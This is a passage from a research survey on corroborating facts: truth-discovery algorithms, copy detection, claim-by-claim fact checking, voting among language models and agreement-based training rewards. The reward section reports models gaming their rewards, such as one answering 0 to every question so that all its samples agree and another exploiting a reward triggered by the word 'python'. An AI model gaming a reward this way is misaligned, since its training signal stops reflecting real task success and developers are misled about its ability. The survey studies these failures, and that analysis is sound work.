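Even perfect corroboration shows only that a claim is true, and a true claim may not help with the task, like the company's founding year in the agent's notes. More certainty about a relevant claim can also be useless if it doesn't change what anyone does. Suppose acting on a false claim does nine times as much harm as acting on a true one does good, so it makes sense to act only when the claim is more than 90% likely to be true. One source that is right 80% of the time is not enough. A second that agrees raises the probability to 94%, which is enough to act on. A third that agrees raises it to 98.5% but doesn't change the decision, so consulting a third source after two have agreed is useful only because it might disagree.

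Sources that agree can also go out of date together. If three people each checked a shop's opening hours correctly last spring but the hours changed in June, all three reports are now wrong. The reports are not independent evidence about today's hours, because the same change made all of them false. Li and colleagues list out-of-date data among the reasons sources conflict. The height of Everest that their survey gave as true in 2015 is no longer official, because China and Nepal announced a new height of about 29,032 feet in 2020. Old web pages that agree on the earlier height support a claim about the earlier measurement.

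A system that used corroboration as its outcome metric would also favour facts that many sources happen to mention. The capital of France would score very highly, while an allergy that a user mentioned once would score near the bottom. If the system deleted poorly corroborated entries to save space, it would delete the record of the allergy.

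## Weighing sources and discounting copies

A majority vote counts every source equally, even if one of them is usually wrong or has copied another. False stories can win such a vote simply by spreading. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

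Truth discovery is the joint estimation of which claims are true and which sources are reliable. A source is probably reliable if most of its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if reliable sources support it. Since neither is known at the start, the usual algorithm alternates between them:

1. Give every source the same accuracy, such as 80%.
2. Use the sources' accuracies to calculate the probability of each claim.
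3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the accuracies settle.

### Five sources and five researchers

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, illustrate the problem with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Source A lists all five correctly. D and E copied from C, and E added an error.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
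|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS |
| DeWitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

A vote among A, B and C gets four researchers right and ends in a three-way tie for Carey. Adding D and E makes the result worse, because C's wrong answers about DeWitt, Carey and Halevy then win with three of the five votes each.

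Truth discovery can break the tie for Carey. Suppose each question has n possible wrong answers, all equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a source with accuracy a then gets the weight

w = na / (1 − a).

To score an answer, the algorithm multiplies the weights of the sources that give it. An answer that no source gives scores 1. The probability of an answer is its score divided by the sum of the scores of all n + 1 possible answers.

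With n = 5 and a starting accuracy of 80%, every source has a weight of 20. A, B and C each list a different employer for Carey, so those three employers score 20 each and the three unlisted ones score 1 each. This gives UCI a probability of 20/63, or 32%. For each of the other four researchers, A agrees with at least one other source, while B and C agree with another source less often, so step 3 changes the accuracies to 83% for A, 65% for B and 47% for C. UCI's probability rises to 59% in the second round and 70% in the third.

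Dong and colleagues use accuracies of 97%, 60% and 40% for their calculation. These give weights of about 162, 7.5 and 3.3, so the probability of UCI is

162 / (162 + 7.5 + 3.3 + 3) = 0.92.

The logarithms printed in the example do not match this formula. If the loop keeps running, A's estimated accuracy approaches 100%, even though every round uses the same fifteen entries.

The loop can also become confident in wrong answers. Starting again from 80% with all five sources, it gives BEA a probability of 99% in the first round. It then lowers A's accuracy to 42% and raises that of C and D to 98%. Li and colleagues say in their survey of the field that truth discovery can find the right answer even when most sources give the same wrong one. This works only if those sources look unreliable on other questions, and copies make them look reliable by agreeing with them.

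### Detecting copies

Independent sources rarely make the same mistake, so a shared false value is strong evidence of copying. A shared true value is weak evidence because accurate sources often agree just by being right.

Suppose a copier takes each value from the original with probability c and otherwise finds its own, with accuracy a. Each question that both sources answer then multiplies the odds of copying by one of these factors:

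- same true value: 1 − c + c/a
- same false value: 1 − c + cn/(1 − a)
- different values: 1 − c

If c and a are both 0.8 and there are ten possible wrong answers, the factors are 1.2 for a shared correct answer, 40.2 for a shared wrong answer and 0.2 for a differing answer. One shared wrong answer is therefore about as much evidence of copying as twenty shared correct ones.

In the table of researchers, A and B share three true values and differ on two. With even starting odds, five possible wrong answers and c = 0.8, the formula gives a 91% chance that they are independent. C and D share two true values and three false ones, so their chance of being independent is less than 0.1%.

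This calculation uses the correct answers, which the algorithm doesn't have. Instead, the algorithm weighs each shared value by the current probability that the value is false, then updates its estimates of copying, truth and accuracy in turn. Dong and colleagues stress that it must look for copying from the first round. Otherwise the copied source wins the early votes, and the algorithm treats the mistakes its copiers repeat as true.

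Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, follow these rounds in an example with ten sources that list US state capitals. For New York, three sources give Albany, three give New York City and three give Buffalo. After one round, New York City has a probability of 84% and Albany 7%. Albany rises to 77% in the second round and 94% by the fifth. By then, the estimated chance that two sources are independent is 0.004% for a pair that shares four values, three of them false, and 79% for another pair that shares four true values.

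The algorithm keeps part of a suspected copier's vote, because a copier may have found some values itself. It counts one source in full and multiplies each later source's vote by the probability that the source didn't copy the value from any source already counted. If C, D and E are almost certainly linked and c is 0.8, their votes count as 1, 0.2 and 0.04, or 1.24 instead of 3. This corrects the answers for DeWitt and Halevy, where A and B together have nearly two votes. For Carey, BEA would still beat UCI by 1.24 to 1, so the algorithm also needs the accuracy weights.

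Dong and colleagues tested the method on listings from AbeBooks.com, where 877 bookshops gave author names for 1,263 books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books.

| Method | Author lists fully correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with similar lists supporting each other | 89% |

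Discounting copies helped more than weighting by accuracy. Being copied was a poor sign of quality. A vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right for just 58% of the books.

The most common error in the majority vote was a missing author. Two shops could easily make this error independently, for instance if both listed only the first two names, and the method would then wrongly classify one of them as a copier. Discounting their agreement about authors would still be right, because a shared habit makes errors coincide just as copying does. The mistake would matter more if someone used the result to accuse a shop of plagiarism, or to give less weight to the prices it lists.

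### When the algorithms beat voting

*Corroborating Information from Disagreeing Views* (Galland, Abiteboul and colleagues, 2010) introduced three other truth discovery algorithms, Cosine, 2-Estimates and 3-Estimates, which also count disagreement as evidence against a claim. The last estimates how hard each claim is to get right, so that a source can't earn a high reputation just by answering easy questions.

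In *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), Waguih and Berti-Équille rebuilt twelve truth discovery algorithms and compared them with majority voting on five real datasets. The comparison was only partly independent, since Berti-Équille had helped develop the copy-detection method. They concluded that no algorithm had a clear advantage over voting. The best algorithm for each dataset had higher precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) than voting, by an average of 3.2 points, and took 18 seconds longer.

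Eighteen seconds matters little in most uses. The more serious problem is that a different algorithm was best on each dataset, so a developer would need some correct answers to choose between them. On every dataset, the average precision of all the methods tested was slightly below that of voting. 3-Estimates also gave different results from one run to the next.

Copy detection raised one algorithm's precision from 79% to 91% for flight times and gates, where voting reached 82%, but lowered it from 64% to 52% for weather. Waguih and Berti-Équille attribute the poor result for weather to the natural similarity of the data, which the algorithm treats as meaningful.

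Their choice of metric also hid some of the benefit. On the AbeBooks data, voting had a precision of 98%, far above the 71% in the earlier study, probably because precision doesn't penalise missing authors. An algorithm called TruthFinder had almost the same precision as voting but found 92% of the correct answers, compared with 80% for voting. Someone who wanted complete author lists would have good reason to prefer it.

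In simulations where 80% of the sources were always wrong and there were few competing answers, most of the algorithms did worse than random guessing. These algorithms need sources that give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

The simplest way to detect copying compares every pair of sources in every round, which becomes slow when there are many sources. It exceeded the limits of Waguih and Berti-Équille's computers on a dataset with 771,132 sources. *Scaling up Copy Detection* reduces the time by a factor of 100 to 1,000 by checking the values most likely to be false first and stopping once it is clear whether one source copied another. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that truth discovery recalculates everything together, while a live memory shared by several agents has to accept or reject each new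 entry immediately.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

The largest test of truth discovery described here took place at Google. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) used 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs had extracted from more than 2 billion web pages. Many of the errors came from the extraction programs, not the websites.

Google's paper "Knowledge-Based Trust" gives an example with eight pages and five extraction programs. Four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Some of the programs misread the pages, so together they extract each answer twelve times. An algorithm that treats every combination of page and program as a source produces a tie. Google's model estimates separately whether a page contains a fact and whether the fact is true. It can then identify two of the programs as unreliable, and not count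 their errors against a correct page.

A website's Knowledge-Based Trust (KBT) is the estimated probability that a fact it gives is correct. Across 2,000 websites, KBT had almost no relationship with PageRank, which scores pages by the links they receive. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by KBT. KBT could therefore give a search engine information that links and clicks leave out.

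KBT is still a proxy for whether a site is useful and trustworthy. The researchers examined 100 websites with a KBT above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Twelve of the other 15 had too few non-trivial facts. A site about Hindi films, for example, can be right thousands of times by listing each film's language as Hindi. If Google had ranked pages by KBT, publishers could have raised their scores by adding obvious facts.

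Adding some outside knowledge improved the estimates more than the better model did. Modelling extraction errors separately reduced the average squared error in the facts' probabilities from 0.131 to 0.105. The error fell further, to 0.054, when the sites' initial accuracies came from Freebase, an existing database, instead of all being equal. Part of this gain may be circular, because Freebase also supplied many of the answers used in the test.

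The system did not detect copying, which the researchers could not yet do for billions of sources. A mistake that thousands of websites had copied from one page could therefore look well supported.

### Checking generated text claim by claim

Truth discovery starts with claims that are already in a table, but a language model's answer may mix dozens of true and false claims in a few paragraphs. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to score such text. The system splits an answer into short statements with one fact each, searches a trusted source for relevant passages, and has a language model judge whether the passages support each statement. The score is the share of statements that the source supports.

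Human checkers compared biographies written by three AI systems against Wikipedia, at a cost of $4 per biography. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from Perplexity, which could search the web. An automatic version of the check came within 2 points of each figure.

That error rate applies to the total score and is a poor guide to the accuracy of single judgements. Suppose a source supports 60 of 100 facts, and a checker wrongly rejects 10 of those and wrongly accepts 10 others. It reports the correct score of 60% but has misjudged 20 facts. A checker that tossed a coin for every fact would score each model at about 50%, which is only 7.5 points off for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT. As a checker in the study, ChatGPT judged single facts better than a smaller model did. But most of its errors were wrongly accepted facts, which inflated the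 total score, while the smaller model's errors largely cancelled out.

No single checker stayed within 2 points for all three models. The one that was best for InstructGPT and ChatGPT underestimated Perplexity's score by 9.9 points. Such errors may be acceptable to someone who only wants to compare two models, but a system that uses the judgements to decide which facts to store or delete needs each judgement to be right.

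The score also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. A model can raise its score by writing three safe facts instead of forty, so Min and colleagues recommend also reporting the number of facts and how often the model declines to answer.

SAFE, released in 2024, checks facts against the web instead of Wikipedia. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), it uses a language model to split an answer into facts, search for each one and judge the results. Later systems change parts of this process. VeriScore checks only claims that can be verified. FIRE, from 2025, searches again only if it is not yet confident in a verdict. FaStFact skips searches it classifies as unnecessary and reads longer passages of the documents it finds.

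Splitting the text into claims is now the most reliable step. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a language model had split from longer answers. Only one misstated the original, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without their context, for instance because they used "he" without naming the person.

Evidence is much harder to find and judge when the claims are technical. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on research reports written by AI systems. All the checkers in this table used the model GPT-4.1.

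| Checker | Correct verdicts | Supported claims it accepted | Accepted claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |

Judging from the mix of claims, a checker that accepted every claim would have been right about 60% of the time, more often than VeriScore, SAFE or FIRE. Those three mostly read the short excerpts in search results, but the evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a whole paper. GPT-Researcher had the opposite problem and accepted almost everything, including claims that only loosely resembled its documents. DeepFact-Eval reads the full report for context, searches for documents, and then asks detailed questions about each one. With GPT-5, its error rate fell to 12.8%.

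DeepFact-Eval had an advantage in this test because it had helped to write the answer key. The key had gone through three rounds of revision in which an AI checker proposed corrections and human experts accepted or rejected them, and DeepFact-Eval was the checker in two of those rounds. Its results on two older datasets, 84.6% and 82.0%, suggest that most of its lead is real. However, it costs $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, and a single report can contain hundreds of claims. Checking ten related claims together reduces the cost to $0.21 each but lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

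### Unverified and false claims

A low score from such a checker doesn't always mean that the text is full of errors. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's claims that the human checkers had marked as unsupported. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted only 13 of them. The checkers had marked another seven as unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention them, such as a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. The other ten included opinions, irrelevant statements and mistakes by the checkers.

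How much a missing mention counts against a claim depends on how likely the source was to mention it if it were true. Suppose an encyclopedia lists 90% of an actor's real films and no false ones. If a film is missing, the odds that the actor appeared in it fall by 90%. But if the encyclopedia mentions only 5% of the actor's real charitable gifts, and again no false ones, the odds that the actor made an unmentioned gift fall by 5%.

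Huang and colleagues label claims as supported, contradictory or inconclusive. They merge the last two labels when they score the checkers, so the published accuracies don't show how well each checker distinguishes a false claim from one it couldn't verify. They note that checkers that rely on excerpts often mark a claim as unsupported when the search has failed.

The distinction between contradicted and unverified claims matters most when a system acts on the result. A knowledge store should correct or remove a contradicted claim, but it could keep an unverified one with a warning and search again later. If it deletes both, it will gradually lose facts about obscure subjects and keep those about famous ones. A model trained to produce claims that a checker can support would develop the same bias. Wikipedia supported a far smaller share of LLMpedia's claims about obscure subjects than of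 those about famous ones, but the share it contradicted was hardly any higher.

### Copied and machine-written pages

A claim that appears in many places online may have only one origin. News sites republish agency reports, and many articles closely follow a company's press release. A checker that finds five articles confirming a claim may therefore count five sources, even if all five repeat one press release and together support the claim no more than the release does alone.

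*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) studies this mistake in language models that judge claims or keep learning from the news. It contrasts their behaviour with the two-source rule in journalism, which counts independent sources instead of publications. Grouping articles by event is too crude a remedy, because two reporters who each witnessed the same event would count as one source. A checker has to find out whether each article contains original reporting.

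Asking the model to watch for unreliable documents may not help much. In a small trial in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of the documents it had found before rewriting its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. An unreliable document can also be hard to recognise if it agrees with the model's existing beliefs. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted a source's mistake more often when it matched a wrong answer they already considered plausible.

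Machine-written pages are a new way for sources to share an origin. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, refers to NewsGuard's count of 2,089 news websites with undisclosed AI-generated content. In an experiment in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), 67% of the available pages were machine-written, but they made up more than 80% of the pages the search returned. The answers' accuracy stayed stable, so a developer who measured only accuracy would not have noticed that the answers now depended on a much narrower set of sources, with fewer independent pages left to reveal a future mistake.

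The support can even be circular, as when a language model generates a made-up fact, someone publishes it, and a checker later counts the page as confirmation. The same cycle occurs when an agent learns a bad rule from its own records, but here the record is a public web page that the system's developers can't delete.

Copy detection based on shared mistakes compares facts and ignores wording, so it could in principle catch pages written by the same model even if no two of them share a sentence. Two such pages may repeat the same error although neither copied the other, and the method would rightly discount their agreement. But it needs many facts from each source, and two short articles that share one claim give it almost nothing to compare. In Google's data, 74% of web addresses supplied fewer than five facts.

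A checker therefore has to trace a single claim through quotations, links and publication dates to where it first appeared. A knowledge store can make this easier by recording each entry's origin when the entry is saved. The shared-memory system in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* keeps such records in a linked chain. If the press release turns out to be wrong, a store with these records can find every entry that depends on it, including those that seemed to have five sources.

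## Agreement between language models as a check on facts

When a system can't trace a claim to its origin, it can check whether several answers from language models agree. In self-consistency, the system samples several answers to one question from a single model and takes the most common. Cross-model consensus instead takes one answer from each of several separately trained models. Neither method needs an answer key, but they expose different errors.

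### Repeated samples from one model

Taking a majority vote over repeated samples removes slips that vary from one attempt to the next, but not an error that the model makes on most attempts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 30% of attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 60%. A vote over a hundred samples will almost always choose the wrong answer, which is worse than the 30% accuracy of a single sample.

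Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much error remains after averaging answers. They gave 15 open models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities, and measured the errors in powers of ten. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If each answer had been equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been 74–79%. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest current models.

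*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared the two methods directly. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and each method chose one. Self-consistency chose the most common answer among the twelve. For cross-model consensus, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once without seeing Qwen's solutions, and the method chose the solution whose answer matched that of most of these three models. The last column shows how often at least one of the twelve solutions was correct, which is the highest accuracy any method of choosing could achieve.

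| Test | Problems | Self-consistency | Cross-model consensus | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

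On AIME 2024, cross-model consensus found the right solution for 17 of 30 problems, against 11 for self-consistency, a gain of 20 percentage points. On GPQA it gained only five questions out of 198 (2.5 points), which could be chance. When DeepSeek wrote the solutions instead, the gain was again 20 points on AIME 2024 and rose to 6.6 points on GPQA. Asking Qwen to score its own solutions was worse than either method, finding the right solution for 9 problems (30.0%) on AIME 2024.

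Some of this gain could come from adding stronger models rather than different ones. To separate the two effects, Liu compared panels of distinct models with panels that sampled each of the same models repeatedly, which keeps the average accuracy equal. The distinct models did 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems, but the difference was close to zero on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

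Different models also err on many of the same questions. The correlation between errors is 1 if they always occur together and 0 if they are independent. It averaged 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different developers.

### The probability of a unanimous error

Liu calls the rate at which every model gives the same wrong answer the shared-error floor, since no vote can detect such errors, and derives it from four numbers: the number of models M, their average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and a shared-misconception rate s. The last is the probability that a model that errs gives the one wrong answer that other models also tend to give. Then

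P(all agree on one wrong answer) = s^M × ∏ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j),

where the product runs over j from 0 to M − 1, and k = 1/ρ − 1.

The product is the probability that all M models err. Its derivation assumes that each question has a difficulty, which sets every model's chance of answering correctly, and that the models err independently once the difficulty is fixed. It also assumes that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Because difficulty affects all the models, they tend to fail together on hard questions.

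If four models have an accuracy of 0.7, an error correlation of 0.3 and a shared-misconception rate of 0.5, then k is 2.33 and the four factors are 0.30, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.69. The first factor is the first model's error rate, and each later factor is the rate at which the next model errs when all the earlier ones have. All four err on 6.6% of questions. They all choose the common wrong answer in one sixteenth of those cases, or about 0.4% of all questions. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.05%, so the correlation makes the models about eight times as likely to agree on a wrong answer.

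Under the same assumptions, the four models are all correct on 40% of questions, so about 1% of their unanimous answers are wrong. Raising the shared-misconception rate from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the share of wrong unanimous answers to almost 10%. A panel's reliability depends heavily on whether its members make the same mistake or different ones when they fail on the same question.

Liu measured how often four models agreed unanimously and how often they were wrong when they did.

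| Test | Unanimous answers | Unanimous and wrong (the floor) | Share of unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 3.0% | 23.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 14.3% | 29.8% |

The floor was near zero on three of the four sets of competition mathematics, but on the fourth, OlympiadBench, it was higher than on GPQA. The zeros for AIME are based on only 16 unanimous answers. Even if one in ten unanimous answers were wrong, all 16 would be right nearly one time in five.

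The floor can mislead readers about how far to trust agreement. The models rarely agreed on GPQA, so even with a rate of only 3%, 6 of their 26 unanimous answers were marked wrong. Liu inspected all six and found that two were correct but in a format that the grading program rejected. The other four came from habits the models shared. For example, all four models gave the energy needed to form a compound per mole, which is the usual convention, while the answer key gave it per gram.

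MMLU-Pro's ten answer options can explain little of its high floor, though Liu attributes the floor to them, arguing that they force wrong answers to coincide. Four models choosing at random among the nine wrong options would all agree once in 729 times, so most of the floor must come from wrong options that attract every model, or from faults in the answer key or the grading. The formula with a single common wrong answer predicted a floor of 41% for MMLU-Pro, while a version that allows several predicted 15.5%, close to the measured 14.3%.

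A developer can take a vote among models without knowing any correct answers, but needs some to use the formula, because measuring accuracy, error correlation and the shared-misconception rate requires knowing which answers are wrong. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled questions are enough.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Larger collections of models also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

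Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models may be converging. Faults in the answer key could contribute to the pattern, because two accurate models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Well-written tests also include tempting wrong options, so random choice is a low standard for comparison.

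Correlated errors make a large panel of models less informative than the same number of independent judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much information as two independent votes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions on Colombian law. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer.

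Majority voting helped somewhat, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about 10 percentage points above their average accuracy of 74.6%. A developer who didn't know which model was best would probably have done better with the vote than with a model chosen at random. But by the calculation behind Condorcet's theorem, a majority of 15 models with that average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time if they had erred independently, so shared errors removed more than half of the possible gain.

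These results conflict with Liu's less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. Liu mainly compared a panel with repeated samples from one model, whereas the Colombian study compared a panel with the best of 15 models. Liu also says that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the models are very unequal. In Liu's programming test, the panel's choice was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the best single model. The Colombian panel was very unequal, with accuracies from 57.7% to 90.5%, and every model had one vote.

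The questions also differ, because wrong answers to a competition problem can scatter over hundreds of numbers, while a legal question with four options has only three wrong answers, and one of them is often much more plausible than the others. Some of the hardest Colombian questions also depended on a document the researchers hadn't supplied or on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data, and adding models can't help when none of them has the necessary information.

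Choosing models from different developers is a common precaution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much it helps when two models judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

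Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

Mixing model families had an even smaller measured benefit. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgement with a probe, a simple classifier that works from the model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For yes-or-no claims, a developer choosing a second model should therefore prioritize its accuracy over its difference from the first.

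A developer can also detect some shared errors without labels by presenting each claim along with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, and these cases make up a larger share of the errors as models become more consistent.

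Developers who know the correct answers to some questions can learn how much weight to give each model. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a program to choose among three small models' answers, using features such as how similar the answers were and which model gave each one. The program beat the best single model by 4.6 points on average and majority voting by 8.1, so majority voting again did worse than the best model. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) fitted weights for 15 models on 160 older forecasting questions. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecast was more accurate than each individual model and every simple average.

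### Agents that read one another's answers

In the experiments above, the models answered separately. In multi-agent systems, the models often discuss a question first, which makes their final agreement weaker evidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of agents estimate a quantity, read each other's estimates and revise their own over two further rounds. Within teams of five, the spread of estimates shrank by 93%, but the members' shared error hardly changed. Estimates improved at least as much when agents revised them without seeing anyone else's.

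An operator who treated a narrow spread as a sign of accuracy would have become far more confident in nearly the same wrong estimates. The operator can avoid this by recording each agent's answer before the discussion and measuring agreement on those answers, and can still use the revised ones.

Once most agents hold a false belief, they can keep it going by copying from each other. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, models a shared record with 16 entries that agents keep rewriting. At each step, an agent reads three random entries and overwrites a random one with the answer that most of the three give. If a fraction x of the entries is wrong, the new entry is wrong with probability

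3x² − 2x³.

When 14 of the 16 entries are wrong, this figure is 96%, so the few correct entries soon disappear. When fewer than half are wrong, the errors tend to disappear instead.

An outside check in this model replaces one random entry with the true value. On average, nine checks in a row bring the share of wrong entries below half. But a 95% chance of lasting recovery requires 23 checks, because some checks replace entries that are already correct and the agents can drift back to the false answer afterwards. Checking each of the 16 entries once would correct the whole record, and so would looking up the true value once and copying it to every entry.

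The arithmetic assumes that agents follow the majority exactly. In an experiment with two real language models, the timing of the checks made no clear difference. Still, the arithmetic shows why checking a few entries may not fix a shared memory if the agents then overwrite the corrections.

### Agreement as a training reward

A developer can also use agreement as the outcome metric and train a model to increase it. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple version. The model writes 64 answers to a problem, and a program finds the most common one. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

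In early results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. The model trained on the test problems without their answers, and its gains carried over to other mathematics tests. After training, its single attempts were more accurate than its original majority vote, so it had learned to do more than repeat the answers that won that vote.

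At the start of training on AIME 2024, the model's most common answer was correct for only 37% of problems, but Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly received a reward of 0.

However, a high share of correct rewards doesn't fully explain the improvement. Suppose that 11 of 64 answers give the most common wrong result, 3 are correct, and the other 50 are less common wrong answers. The program rewards the 11 and gives 0 to the rest, so 50 of the 64 rewards are right, but the only answers it makes more likely on that problem are wrong.

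Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation. Each training step updates the same model weights using a large batch of problems, and less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to a problem comes from that problem itself. Correct majorities on different problems push the weights in a common direction, while wrong majorities push them in unrelated directions and largely cancel. The combined push of 100 unrelated errors is only about 10 times that of one error, whereas 100 pushes in the same direction add up to 100 times one push.

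In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update based on majority votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues also reversed 30% of the true labels. Reversing them at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing them by a single rule based on answer length ruined it.

Longer training runs support the distinction between random reward errors and errors a model can learn to exploit. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 although the rewards for a random 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. In another, the reward wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", which the model could learn to exploit, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

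Majority voting is exploitable because a model can earn full reward by always giving the same answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that did so after 846 steps of training on science problems. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel. It received full reward because all its attempts agreed.

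Agreement can also rise without such an obvious failure. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 with either majority votes or true answers. Agreement among the model's samples rose much faster with votes, but accuracy did not rise with it. A review, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), cites a finding by Shafayat and others that a model trained on its own majority votes can improve at first, then collapse once it learns to exploit them. This resembles overoptimising against a reward model, except that the metric can also get worse as the model supplying the votes changes.

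*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if a model keeps training on its majority answer to a single problem, the probability of its initially most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. This is compatible with the early gains because training on many problems can change which answer is most likely before the model settles on one. Wilson and colleagues also expect errors to accumulate if the model keeps returning to the same problems. Even in their experiments, training on true answers eventually produced a better model than training on votes.

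### Coherence across questions

Agreement among answers to different questions can be a better training signal than agreement among repeated answers to one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method called internal coherence maximization:

1. The model labels every example in a set, for instance by marking claims as true or false.
2. A program resolves contradictions between the labels, preferring those that the model considers more probable.
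3. The program divides the examples into groups. For each group, it trains the model on the labels of all the other groups and has it relabel that group.
4. The program resolves any new contradictions, and the process repeats.

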